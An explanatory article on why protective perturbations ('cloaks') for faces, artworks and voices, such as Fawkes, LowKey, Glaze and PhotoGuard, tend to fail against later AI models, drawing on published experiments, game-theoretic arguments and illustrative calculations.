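# Why protective perturbations for faces, artworks and voices tend to fail against later AI models

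## What is a cloak, and what is it meant to prevent?

A cloak, also called a protective perturbation, is a small change that someone makes to a photograph, artwork or recording before publishing it, meant to stop AI systems from recognising the face, imitating the style or cloning the voice. The file should look or sound almost the same to people. Researchers have been building cloaks since about 2020, and the public soon took an interest. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports that Fawkes, a tool for face photographs, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

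Suppose a woman runs a portrait of herself through a cloaking tool and posts it online, and the next day a program that collects pictures from the web copies it. Five years later, whoever holds the copy feeds it to a face recogniser or an image generator that did not exist when she posted it. The copy still has only its original cloak. She can delete her post and use newer tools on later pictures, but she cannot change or delete the copy.

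The woman, or the tool acting for her, is the protector, and whoever uses the file against her wishes is the attacker. (Papers on data poisoning often swap these labels, because a cloak is technically an attack on a model.)

### How a small change can mislead a model

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. A face recogniser turns that list into a much shorter one, called an embedding. Its developers train it to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. To identify someone, the system computes the embedding of the new photograph and looks for the nearest one on file. Speech models represent voices in a similar way, and image generators represent whole pictures, including their style.

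Two pictures that look identical can have clearly different embeddings. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found hardly perceptible changes that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. Researchers call a file with such a change an adversarial example, and a cloak is an adversarial example made by the file's owner.

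In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute the effect to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their input. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding the results, and each value can change by at most a tiny amount e. The most damaging change moves every value by the full e, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every change shifts the score in the same direction. The total shift then grows in proportion to n. With random noise of the same strength, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of n. For 100,000 pixel values of similar weight, the chosen change moves the score about 300 times as far as the noise does. Deep networks are not entirely linear, but this is the basic reason why a deliberately chosen change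 can move an embedding a long way even when it is too faint for people to notice.

### The problem a cloaking tool solves

Write x for the original file, d for the change, Φ for the model's step from file to embedding, and e for the perturbation budget, the largest change the cloak may make. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, who gave cloaks their name, start from the aim of moving the embedding as far as possible from where it belongs:

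maximise over d: distance( Φ(x + d), Φ(x) ), subject to |d| ≤ e

Their tool in fact solves a variant. It picks a decoy t, in this case a photograph of someone else, and pulls the embedding towards that:

minimise over d: distance( Φ(x + d), Φ(t) ), subject to |d| ≤ e

The decoy gives the search a direction in a very complicated space. It also keeps the result away from extreme embeddings, which an attacker could detect by screening for outliers. At each small step of the search, the software works out which way to nudge each pixel, nudges it, and trims any change that exceeds the budget.

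There are several ways to measure the budget. PhotoGuard, a 2023 cloak against image editing, caps the change to each number in the file at 16 steps on a scale of 255. Glaze, a 2023 cloak for artworks, uses a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person. Under any measure, the budget is a compromise, because stronger changes usually succeed more often but are easier to see (Guo, Qian and colleagues, *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

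The two formulas don't account for changes to the file after publication, but the protector wants the attacker's system to fail on whatever version it receives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this condition as F(g(x + d)) ≠ y in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of these tools. Here F is the attacker's system, y is the output the attacker wants, and g is anything that happens to the file in between, from routine compression to deliberate cleaning. The protector knows neither F nor g at the time of publication. Even ordinary changes of resolution and colour compression can significantly weaken portrait cloaks, according to *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026).

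### Surrogates, transfer and purification

Since the attacker's model is unknown, the tool computes the cloak on a known one, called the surrogate model, and relies on the cloak also working on other models, which is called transfer. Transfer can be strong. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), adversarial examples from a substitute model misled a commercial Amazon classifier 96% of the time and a Google one 89% of the time, after only 800 queries to the model under attack. But those services already existed and the experimenters could query them, while a protector usually has no such access to the attacker's model. One remedy is to use several surrogates, in the hope that a change that misleads all of them will also mislead the next model. The voice cloak AntiFake does this, according to *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025).

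Many cloaks target image generators, and most current work concerns diffusion models. Training adds random noise to pictures step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. To produce a new image, the model starts from noise and uses the network to remove it step by step. The popular open models do this on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate encoder produces, so the encoder is a natural target for a cloak.

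A general-purpose generator may be unable to imitate a little-known illustrator. An attacker can change that by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes as few as 20 artworks and less than 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card.

Purification is processing a cloaked file so that the cloak loses its effect while the content remains. Diffusion models are well suited to this. Someone adds enough noise to the file to mask the cloak, and the model then removes the noise and the cloak together. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the adversarial change in place and too much destroys the content. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) proposed the method to protect classifiers from malicious inputs,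 but it works the same way on a cloaked portrait.

### The four uses, and what counts as success

Face cloaks are tested on uncloaked photographs, because the woman with the portrait cannot control what a street camera records. Fawkes is meant to make the recogniser learn the wrong features for her face, so that it later matches a clean picture of her to somebody else's name or to none. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore measure protection as the share of clean test photographs that the recogniser gets wrong. Shan's team say that for Fawkes to work, users must cloak most of the pictures of themselves that go online, and that a large number of uncloaked ones can defeat the tool.

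Style mimicry means generating new images in a particular artist's style, usually after fine-tuning. A generator trained on a cloaked portfolio still produces pictures, but they should come out in a different style or as an incoherent mixture. Whether the cloak has worked is therefore a matter of judgement. The Glaze team asked artists to compare imitations with originals, and counted the share who rated the protection successful or very successful. They also had a separate model sort the imitations into art genres, and counted a success when the artist's true genre was missing from its top three guesses. The Glaze developers say on the project's website that the tool is less effective, or ineffective, for styles the base model already knows, such as Van Gogh's.

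Image editing involves a single picture. For example, someone might give a generator a photograph of two men at a tennis match and ask it to put them at a wedding. In the PhotoGuard paper, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) count a cloak as successful if the result looks unrealistic or ignores the request. They compared edits of 60 cloaked pictures with edits of the same pictures without a cloak, using a score that rises as two sets of images grow less alike. Cloaks that misled only the encoder scored 131, and those that targeted the whole generation process, which took more computation, scored 168. These scores should be compared with 83 rather than zero, because random noise of equal strength scored 83 even though the resulting edits were almost identical to the ordinary ones. A high score also doesn't show that a cloak prevented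 harm, since an edit can differ from the one the attacker would otherwise have got and still be harmful. Salman's team aim only to make such edits harder, and they point out that people could already manipulate images with Photoshop.

A recording protected by a voice cloak must still sound like the speaker, but speech that a cloning system makes from it must not. Huang, Lin and colleagues tested both requirements in *Defending Your Voice* (2020), which reported the first known cloak against voice conversion. They used human listeners and speaker-verification software, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. For one of the two conversion systems, the software accepted every clone made from unprotected recordings, but only about 27% of listeners' votes attributed those clones to the original speaker. A cloak that disrupts such clones achieves little, because they convinced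 few listeners even without it. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) still relies on software verdicts, aiming for cloned speech that a verification system rejects.

### Spoiling training, or disrupting a finished model

Cloaks also differ in when they act. Some spoil training, so a model trained on the cloaked files learns something false or nothing useful. Others disrupt an already trained model when the attacker gives it a cloaked file.

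Researchers often call files of the training kind unlearnable examples, after *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). A network learns by reducing its error on the training data. The cloak in that paper makes the error small from the start, so the network finds little left to correct and learns little about the actual picture. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got a larger effect by going the other way and choosing changes that maximise the error of a fixed surrogate. They trained new networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images in ten classes, and then tested them on clean images:

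| Change to the training images | Accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94.6% |
| Random noise | 90.5% |
| Unlearnable examples | 19.9% |
| Error-maximising cloak | 6.3% |

Random guessing would give 10%, so the last network did worse than chance. Fowl's team attribute this to the changes carrying real features of the wrong class, which makes training on them much like training on mislabelled pictures. In this experiment every training image carried a cloak, which no single user could arrange. In a smaller test on faces, the team changed only the pictures of the people being protected, and recognition of those people fell from 86% to 8%.

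Glaze targets training, because mimics fine-tune models on the artworks. PhotoGuard targets an image editor that has already been trained. Voice cloning can work either way. The systems Huang's team attacked need only one voice sample and no further training, while *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) aims to make recordings useless for training. For face recognition, the Fawkes paper describes a company that trains on scraped photographs, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think large systems more typically use a ready-made network to compute the embeddings and only add the scraped photographs to the list of known faces.

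Protecting the woman's portrait therefore requires guessing how it will be used as well as which model will process it. A cloak made for one use does not protect against the others. When the Glaze team tested Fawkes and a later face cloak, LowKey, against style mimicry, both did poorly, even when the changes to the images were plainly visible. Their explanation is that a face recogniser's embedding holds mainly identity, while a generator's must hold enough to rebuild the picture, including its objects and colours. Shifting the generator's embedding equally far takes a larger perturbation, and most of it affects features other than style.

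### From Fawkes to the tools of 2026

- 2020: Huang and colleagues posted their voice cloak in May. The Fawkes software came out in July.
- 2021: LowKey and *Unlearnable Examples* both appeared in January, and a major update of Fawkes in April.
- 2023: Attention moved to diffusion models. The year brought PhotoGuard, Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth (against fine-tuning on pictures of a person) and AdvDM, which Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, regard as the earliest cloak of this type.
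- 2024 and 2025: Cloaks spread to video animation and to talking heads, which are portraits that software animates to match speech. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, counted more than 30 papers on image protection at leading venues since 2024.
- May 2026: *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) introduced FaceCloak, which needs one photograph of a person and produces a mask for all their other ones.
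- June 2026: *MIRAGE* (2026) took on closed commercial editors such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana. Working out a cloak by querying such a service directly would cost over 50 dollars per picture, so the method instead aims, as its subtitle has it, at "false moderation".
- July 2026: *InkShield* (2026) extended cloaks to handwriting, and confines its changes to the edges of the strokes because noise shows up on blank paper. *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (2026) protects faces from editing by models that both interpret and generate images.
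- October 2026: *Silence-the-Mimic* offered a faster way to compute voice cloaks.

Few of these tools have been tested or used much outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 34 cloaks against finished image and video generators. Only three had been tested on an outside service, not counting surveys of human viewers, and none had evidence of sustained use.

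## Why does having to act first put the protector at a disadvantage?

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected users more than 95% of the time, no matter how a company trained its face recogniser. But they could only test recognisers that existed in 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that such tests miss the main difficulty, which is that the protector has to commit to a cloak before the attacker picks a model. To make this precise, they describe two games. In security research, a game specifies who does what, in which order, and what counts as winning.

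### The static game and the dynamic game

The static game is roughly a laboratory test of a cloak:

1. The protector takes a set of pictures of herself, all labelled with her name.
2. She cloaks them and releases them.
3. The attacker trains a recogniser on the cloaked pictures.
4. The attacker runs it on a new, uncloaked picture of her.
5. She wins if the recogniser gets her name wrong and the cloaked pictures still look close to the originals.

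The attacker already moves second in this setup, but it gets only one attempt with one method. In reality, people keep posting pictures and companies keep collecting them.

The dynamic game therefore runs in rounds. In each round, the protector posts new pictures with the cloak she now thinks best. The attacker adds them to the pictures from all earlier rounds, trains a recogniser on any part of the collection, and tries it on a new picture of her. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the attacker can apply a new method to every picture collected so far, including the earlier ones that her new cloak doesn't cover.

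Suppose the woman with the portrait used one cloaking tool in 2021 and switched to a much better one in 2024. In 2026 a new recogniser is published that defeats the 2021 cloaks but not the 2024 ones. The attacker can train it on the 2021 pictures and ignore the newer ones until a method works on those too. The old pictures are enough to identify her, however good the second tool is. Radiya-Dixit's team call this a retroactive defence (they call the model trainer the defender), and their experiment with two successive versions of Fawkes confirmed that it works.

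They conclude that cloaking can't lead to an arms race, in which each side can answer the other's latest move, because the protector can't change the files that the attacker already holds. An even simpler strategy they describe is for the attacker to use only pictures that people posted before the first face cloaks came out. Even a perfect cloak would come too late for anyone who has such pictures online. *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, also found that none of the existing tools gave strong protection against recognition systems that keep changing.

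The games are about faces, but the protector also moves first in the other uses. Someone who can remove the protection from an artist's 2023 portfolio doesn't need the 2026 one to imitate the style, unless it has changed a lot. Image editing may involve only one file, so the attacker may have no earlier files to use instead, but the attacker still chooses the editing model after the protector has chosen the cloak.

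### Every model against one model

The protector's condition from the previous section, F(g(x + d)) ≠ y, has to hold for every model F and every kind of processing g that anyone can use before the file loses its value. The attacker needs only one combination of F and g for which the condition is false. Since the file doesn't change, the attacker can try a hundred combinations, and each failed attempt takes only some computing time.

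An attacker can also check a new recogniser on people whose names and clean pictures are already on file, but Radiya-Dixit's team point out that the protector will probably never learn whether her cloak worked.

Researchers recognized that the order of moves mattered before anyone built face cloaks of this kind. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask who goes first and whether the game repeats in every contest over adversarial examples. They argue that any fixed procedure for altering files leaves a characteristic statistical pattern. Whoever moves second can collect samples of the altered files and train a model on them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls this case easy for the side with the model, which can "just train on the attacks, or design some preprocessing to remove them".

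Both works are about malicious inputs, so the attacker is the side that alters the files. Both also note that most research on adversarial examples uses the opposite order, in which one side settles on a model and the other then computes a change against it. Experiments in that order gave adversarial examples much of their reputation for being hard to stop. When Carlini and Wagner broke a series of detectors for adversarial examples, for instance, they could fit their changes to those detectors. Someone who cloaks a portrait today can't fit her changes to a recogniser from 2031, so those results are weak evidence of how long her cloak will last.

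### Attackers who wait and attackers who study the tool

An oblivious attacker, one who knows nothing about cloaks, can still defeat them. For example, a company switches to a more accurate recogniser when one comes out, runs it on its stored pictures, and can now identify people whose cloaks had worked against the old one.

A cloaking tool has to be public for ordinary people to use it, so an adaptive attacker can run it right away too. The attacker can apply it to pictures of other people to get clean and cloaked versions of the same face, then train a model to treat the two alike, hoping the model will also ignore the tool's changes to everybody else's pictures. This doesn't require knowing how the tool works inside. It is also easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples to make it resistant. Those examples have to change whenever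 the model does, because someone can always compute new ones against the latest version, whereas the cloaks in the attacker's collection stay the same.

Something similar can happen by accident. Many users will have both cloaked and uncloaked pictures online, because they forgot to cloak some or a friend posted others. A model trained on both will tend to learn features that the cloak doesn't disturb.

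Zhang and colleagues found that claims of protection fail most often when an informed attacker tests them. They point out that a cloak's resistance to routine processing is weak evidence that it will resist someone who is trying to remove it.

A tool could give each user's cloak a secret random component, so that a model trained on other people's cloaks doesn't learn to ignore that user's. Radiya-Dixit's team raise this idea in a footnote, but existing tools don't achieve it, and the team call designing one that does an open problem. It is probably difficult because all the cloaks have to mislead the same surrogate, so they likely share features that an attacker's model can learn. Secret randomness also wouldn't help against an oblivious attacker, who never looks at the tool.

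### In front of a camera, the order reverses

Now suppose the woman wants to walk past a camera connected to a face recogniser. The operator has already chosen the model, and she can choose face paint or glasses afterwards. If they fail, she can try something else the next day. Radiya-Dixit's team say this order favours the person trying to avoid recognition. According to *SoK*, it also doesn't matter here whether she has old, uncloaked pictures online, but she has to wear the disguise wherever there might be a camera.

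Moving second helps the wearer less when she can't inspect the system. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed painted stripes and chevrons using recognisers they had, and looked for patterns that also misled other recognisers. They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs. Without paint, ten recognisers matched the volunteers correctly 99.5% of the time on average. The average fell to 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best optimised pattern. One version of FaceNet, a 2015 design, fell to 49%, but the three recognisers built on transformers, a more recent kind of network, all stayed above 90%. A wearer who has to guess the model therefore faces the same transfer problem with this disguise as with a cloak.

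Several volunteers also reported that the paint stopped their phones from recognising them. They could see at once whether a disguise worked on a phone and keep repainting until it did, but they couldn't see whether it worked on a street camera.

The advantage also ends if the operator keeps the footage. *SoK* calls avoiding recognition at the camera "one-time protection" because the operator may later add the new images to the database. A recording of a painted face, like a cloaked portrait, stays the same, and the operator can try newer models on it.

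### Why an old cloak can miss a new model

A small calculation shows how a cloak built on a surrogate can fail against a later model. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. The inputs are brightness values between 0 and 1, and the cloak can change each one by at most 0.03, or about 8 steps on the usual scale of 255. The best cloak moves each input by the full 0.03, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Each change adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the score, so all 10,000 together raise it by 3.0.

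Now the attacker switches to a new model. Its weights are the same size, but some have the opposite sign. Wherever the signs agree, the cloak still adds 0.0003. Wherever they differ, it subtracts 0.0003. If a is the share of inputs on which the signs agree, then

shift on the new model = 3.0 × (2a − 1)

| Share of weights with the same sign | Shift in the new model's score |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.0 |
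| 80% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 50% | about 0 |
| 40% | −0.6 |

If 60% of the signs agree, for example, 6,000 inputs push the right way and 4,000 push back, so the net shift is 2,000 × 0.0003 = 0.6. The cloak loses four fifths of its effect even though most of the two models' weights still have the same sign. If the protector needs a shift of 1.0 to change the answer, at least two thirds of the signs must agree. To get the full 3.0 at 60% agreement, she would have needed to change each input five times as much, by about 38 steps out of 255, which people would probably notice.

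In this example, the new model is as vulnerable as the old one. Someone who knew its weights could also shift its score by 3.0 with the same budget. But the file contains a change chosen for the old model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this weakness offers a durable form of protection, because models trained in today's way keep it through changes of size and design. The approach can therefore carry over to each new generation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives some support with experiments showing that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows, although the cause remains open. This helps people who will cloak new pictures against new models, but it doesn't protect pictures cloaked years ago, because those need the original perturbation to keep working.

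### How well the simple picture fits real networks

In a deep network, the counterpart of the weights is the gradient, which describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. Researchers compare two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example above, the cosine similarity is 2a − 1, so agreement on 60% of the signs gives 0.2. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared models that read handwritten digits and found that the more closely their gradients aligned, the more similar the perturbations most harmful to each model were.

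*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained 16 pairs of small digit-reading networks, half of them to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. Adversarial examples transferred from one network to its partner at a median rate of about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

Perturbations transfer between larger networks better than the linear example would predict. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which in the linear example would mean hardly any transfer. Yet when perturbations were computed on one network, another classified only 5% to 39% of the test pictures correctly, down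 from all of them. They attribute this partly to the boundaries between categories lying in similar places in different networks, even where the gradients differ. They also used large changes, typically around 23 steps out of 255. Changes of less than 2 steps misled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

Transfer is therefore often better than the linear example suggests, especially with a large perturbation budget. There is also reason to expect some of it to last. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained for the same task learn similar things from the data and so end up with similar weights. They gave a deep network's adversarial examples to a much simpler linear model and found that, when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 85% of the time.

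### Perturbations from 2015 on models up to 2020

Radiya-Dixit's team also tested transfer over time, using ImageNet classifiers because researchers had published so many of them over the years. They imagined a user in 2015 who perturbs pictures against four good models of the day at once: GoogLeNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. The budget was 16 steps out of 255. For the four surrogates together, the share of pictures with the right label among the top five guesses fell from 93% to 0%. The team then gave the same perturbed pictures to 14 other models, including these six:

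| Model | Date | Top five, clean | Top five, perturbed | First guess, perturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 93% | 36% | 8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 95% | 44% | 15% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 95% | 58% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 98% | 79% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 97% | 61% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | 97% | 86% | 57% |

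The perturbations still worked well on ResNet-101, a close relative of one of the surrogates, but much less well on the vision transformer, which came five years later. The transformer's top prediction was right for 83% of clean pictures and only 57% of perturbed ones, so the perturbations were still of some use to a user who needed just one wrong prediction.

The decline wasn't steady either. The 2019 model in the table did worse on the perturbed pictures than the 2018 one. This helps the protector little, because an attacker in 2019 could still have used the 2018 model. Protection therefore depends on the most resistant model available so far.

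A better way of computing the perturbations might have slowed the decline. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many methods on 1,000 pictures, again with a budget of 16 steps but mostly with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. A basic method misled ResNet-50 almost every time but a vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. A more refined method, GRA, misled the same transformer 46% of the time and Swin, another transformer design, 71% of the time. So a low transfer rate can result from the method as well as from differences between the models. But a better method can't help files that people cloaked before it was invented.

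Newer published versions of the ResNet models are also harder to mislead, according to the benchmark, because their developers varied the training pictures more. An attacker may therefore get a more resistant model just by downloading a newer version of the same model.

### How long a cloak would have to last

Suppose that each year there is a chance p that somebody publishes a method that defeats a given cloak, and that p stays the same regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance that the cloak still works after T years is then (1 − p)^T. Nobody has measured p, so any values used here are only for illustration.

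| Yearly chance of a break | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a cloak would need a risk of failing of only about 1% each year. That is hard to achieve in a field that changes so fast, and both Fawkes and LowKey failed against models published within a year of their release.

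Ten years is a reasonable period for faces, since Radiya-Dixit's team cite research showing that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. An adult's voice also usually remains recognisable for many years. An artist's style may be worth imitating for a whole career, or longer if people still want pictures in it. If a cloak has a 10% risk of failing each year, it has only about an even chance of lasting six or seven years, so on these assumptions most faces, voices and styles would outlast it.

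Using several tools over the years can make matters worse. Suppose three batches of the woman's pictures each carry a different cloak, and each cloak has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A single readable batch may be enough to identify her, so she may need all three cloaks to last. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since one new purification method could work on all three cloaks, so the real figure is probably between 22% and 60%.

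The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. A popular tool attracts people who want to break it, perhaps soon after its release. A cloak that has already survived several years of serious attempts to break it may be safer than a new one. The formula only shows how quickly a modest yearly risk adds up.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that models will keep changing in ways that make old cloaks less effective. If future models shared a weakness that protectors could already target, a cloak could last much longer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) hints at this possibility. It found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained surrogates transferred to other models better than those computed on ordinary surrogates, perhaps because they rely on features that more models share. However, it tested only models that already existed.

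Slower progress in AI would also help protectors, but mainly against oblivious attackers. An adaptive attacker needs only a copy of the tool and the means to train a model, so they don't have to wait for general progress.

Another assumption in these games is that the attacker keeps the files. If a company had to delete them, or downloaded new copies each time it trained a model, the protector could replace her old cloaks with new ones. She would still have to guess what the next model would be like, but her guess wouldn't be years out of date. The attacker is also assumed to know whose pictures they are. Unlabelled faces are less useful for identifying anyone.

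Waiting also helps an attacker only if the old picture stays useful. A child's face changes much faster than an adult's, so an old picture of a child loses value sooner. Some misuse also depends on timing. A fake picture of a candidate made from a campaign photograph may matter a great deal before the election but very little ten years later, so a cloak that lasts six months could be enough in that case.

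In both games the attacker makes full use of the available methods, but many real attackers will use whatever program they have. A company may also hesitate to accept lower accuracy on everyone else's pictures to identify the few people who use cloaks, although Radiya-Dixit's team showed that it can avoid most of that loss by combining two models. An imperfect cloak can therefore help for a while against careless or uninterested attackers.

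## What happened to face cloaks when newer recognition models appeared?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested their argument about the order of moves on Fawkes and LowKey, two face cloaks publicly available in 2021. Both had done very well in their developers' own tests but did much worse in the new ones, partly because of the recognisers used and partly because of the rule for deciding whether a face matched.

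### From a photograph to a name

A typical recogniser first finds the face in a photograph and locates five points on it, including the eyes and the corners of the mouth. In a step called alignment, it rotates and rescales the picture until those points are in standard positions, then crops it to a fixed frame. A network then turns the cropped picture into an embedding.

To identify someone, the system returns the name attached to the closest stored embedding. To check whether two photographs show the same person, it compares their embeddings and accepts the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold by its false-accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts.

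Under the closest-match rule, a single uncloaked picture can be enough to identify someone. In a made-up example, a new, uncloaked photograph of the woman with the portrait lies 1.3 away from her nearest cloaked picture and 0.9 away from the nearest picture of a stranger. The system returns the stranger's name, so her cloaks have worked. Then a friend posts an uncloaked picture of her that lies 0.4 away from the new photograph. The system now returns her name, however many cloaked pictures it also has on file.

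Some systems instead train a classifier on top of the embeddings. It learns from all of a person's pictures together, so a few uncloaked ones have less effect. Shan and colleagues mostly tested Fawkes against such classifiers, while Radiya-Dixit's team mostly identified people by the closest matching picture.

### How the two tools compute their cloaks

Fawkes shifts the embedding of each of the user's photographs towards that of another person, the decoy. From a random selection of people in a public collection of faces, it picks the one whose average embedding is farthest from the user's photographs. It then computes a separate cloak for each photograph, using a randomly chosen photograph of the decoy as the target. This variety is meant to make the cloaks harder to detect and remove.

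The cloaks' success depended heavily on the surrogate model used to compute them. With an ordinary surrogate, they protected the user every time on Microsoft's recognition service, 34% of the time on Amazon's and never on Face++, a Chinese service. Shan's team then trained the surrogate to resist small changes and computed new cloaks on it. Shifting such a model's embedding requires changing features that other recognisers probably use too, and the new cloaks succeeded every time on all three services. But all these figures come from one co-author's face, with 50 photographs on file and 32 clean ones for testing.

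The same paper already showed protection falling to 64% when the attacker's recogniser had much more training against small changes than the surrogate. The team needed a more visible cloak to bring it back to 100%. They wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof.

LowKey pushes the embedding away from where it belongs, without using a decoy. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) computed that push through every step from photograph to embedding, including alignment, so that the cloak would fit the small picture the network receives. They reported that it cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%. They also warned that the tool doesn't protect users all the time and that specially built systems might get around it.

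### The tests of 2021

Radiya-Dixit's team used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity was the protector. The team cloaked all of that person's stored pictures, which made up 70% of their photographs, and kept the other 30% clean for testing. They left everyone else's pictures unchanged. They repeated this with 20 different protectors, set both tools to their strongest level, and averaged the results.

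The first recogniser tested was WebFace, which the first version of Fawkes used as its surrogate. It misidentified 55% to 77% of the clean photographs of people who used cloaks, compared with 8% for people who did not. The cloaks therefore had a large effect, but even in this favourable case the recogniser correctly identified 23% to 45% of the photographs.

That is well below the 95% protection in the Fawkes paper, partly because of the matching rule. When the team trained a simple classifier on WebFace's embeddings, LowKey and the newer version of Fawkes caused errors on at least 93% of photographs. When the team used the closest match instead, or retrained the whole network, the tools caused errors on 73% to 77%.

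Some features of the tests favoured the person using the cloak. Every stored picture of her was cloaked, and the cloak counted as successful if the recogniser's first match was wrong, although police looking for a suspect may find a list of 50 candidates useful. But the photo collection was tidy and only one person at a time used a cloak, which may have made recognition easier than in real life.

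### Training on the tool's own output

To simulate an adaptive attacker, the team ran the cloaking tools on pictures of 265 of the celebrities, half of the collection, and trained WebFace further on both the clean and cloaked pictures. The people whose pictures were cloaked in the test came from the other half. After this training, the model misidentified them no more often than it misidentified the average person, whichever of the three cloaks they used (two versions of Fawkes and LowKey).

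To check whether this result was specific to FaceScrub, the team also tested the retrained recogniser on PubFig, a separate set of over 11,000 pictures of 150 celebrities. The cloaks failed there too, so the recogniser had apparently learned to ignore the changes the tools make to faces in general, not only to those in FaceScrub.

The team also trained a detector to tell cloaked pictures from clean ones, using pictures of 25 people, and tested it on 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, the detector had 99.8% precision (the share of flagged pictures that were cloaked) and 99.8% recall (the share of cloaked pictures it flagged). A fainter cloak barely helped, as the detector still found 98.4% of pictures cloaked at the weakest Fawkes setting. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures found 99.8% of LowKey pictures, while one trained only on LowKey pictures found 44% of Fawkes pictures.

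An attacker could use a detector to discard cloaked pictures and keep clean ones. Mistakes would do the attacker little harm, since they would only remove a few usable pictures. Radiya-Dixit's team also mention a more worrying use, in which police take an interest in people because they use cloaks. The 99.8% precision would not hold there, because the test had as many cloaked pictures as clean ones. In that test, 99.8% precision implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 2 in 1,000 clean pictures. If only 1 in 1,000 pictures online is cloaked, roughly two out of three flagged pictures would be clean.

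### Recognisers old and new

An oblivious attacker does none of this and only switches to a different recogniser. The team tested the cloaked pictures on seven recognisers, none specially trained against cloaks. In the table, "works" means that the cloak clearly raised the error rate.

| Recogniser | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | LowKey (January 2021) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
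| WebFace | Works (surrogate) | Works | Works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Works | Works |
| Celeb1M | Fails | Works | Works (surrogate, 100% error) |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Works | Fails |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces (2021) | Fails | Fails (16% error) | Fails |

CLIP is a general model from OpenAI that learned from pictures with captions. The team chose it because it differed so much from the usual face recognisers and because small changes to a picture disturb it less. As far as they knew, nobody had built a face recogniser on it before. After fine-tuning, it misidentified about 8% of faces without any cloak. LowKey doubled that error rate, but the recogniser still correctly identified the person using it in about five photographs out of six.

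The dates only partly fit the team's argument. Fawkes 0.3 failed on FaceNet and ArcFace, which were older than the tool, so progress in recognition can't explain that failure. Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace and three months after CLIP. The results show most directly that a cloak can fail against a recogniser that is unlike its surrogates, whatever the recogniser's age. The ImageNet experiment with models up to 2020 is better evidence for a decline over time.

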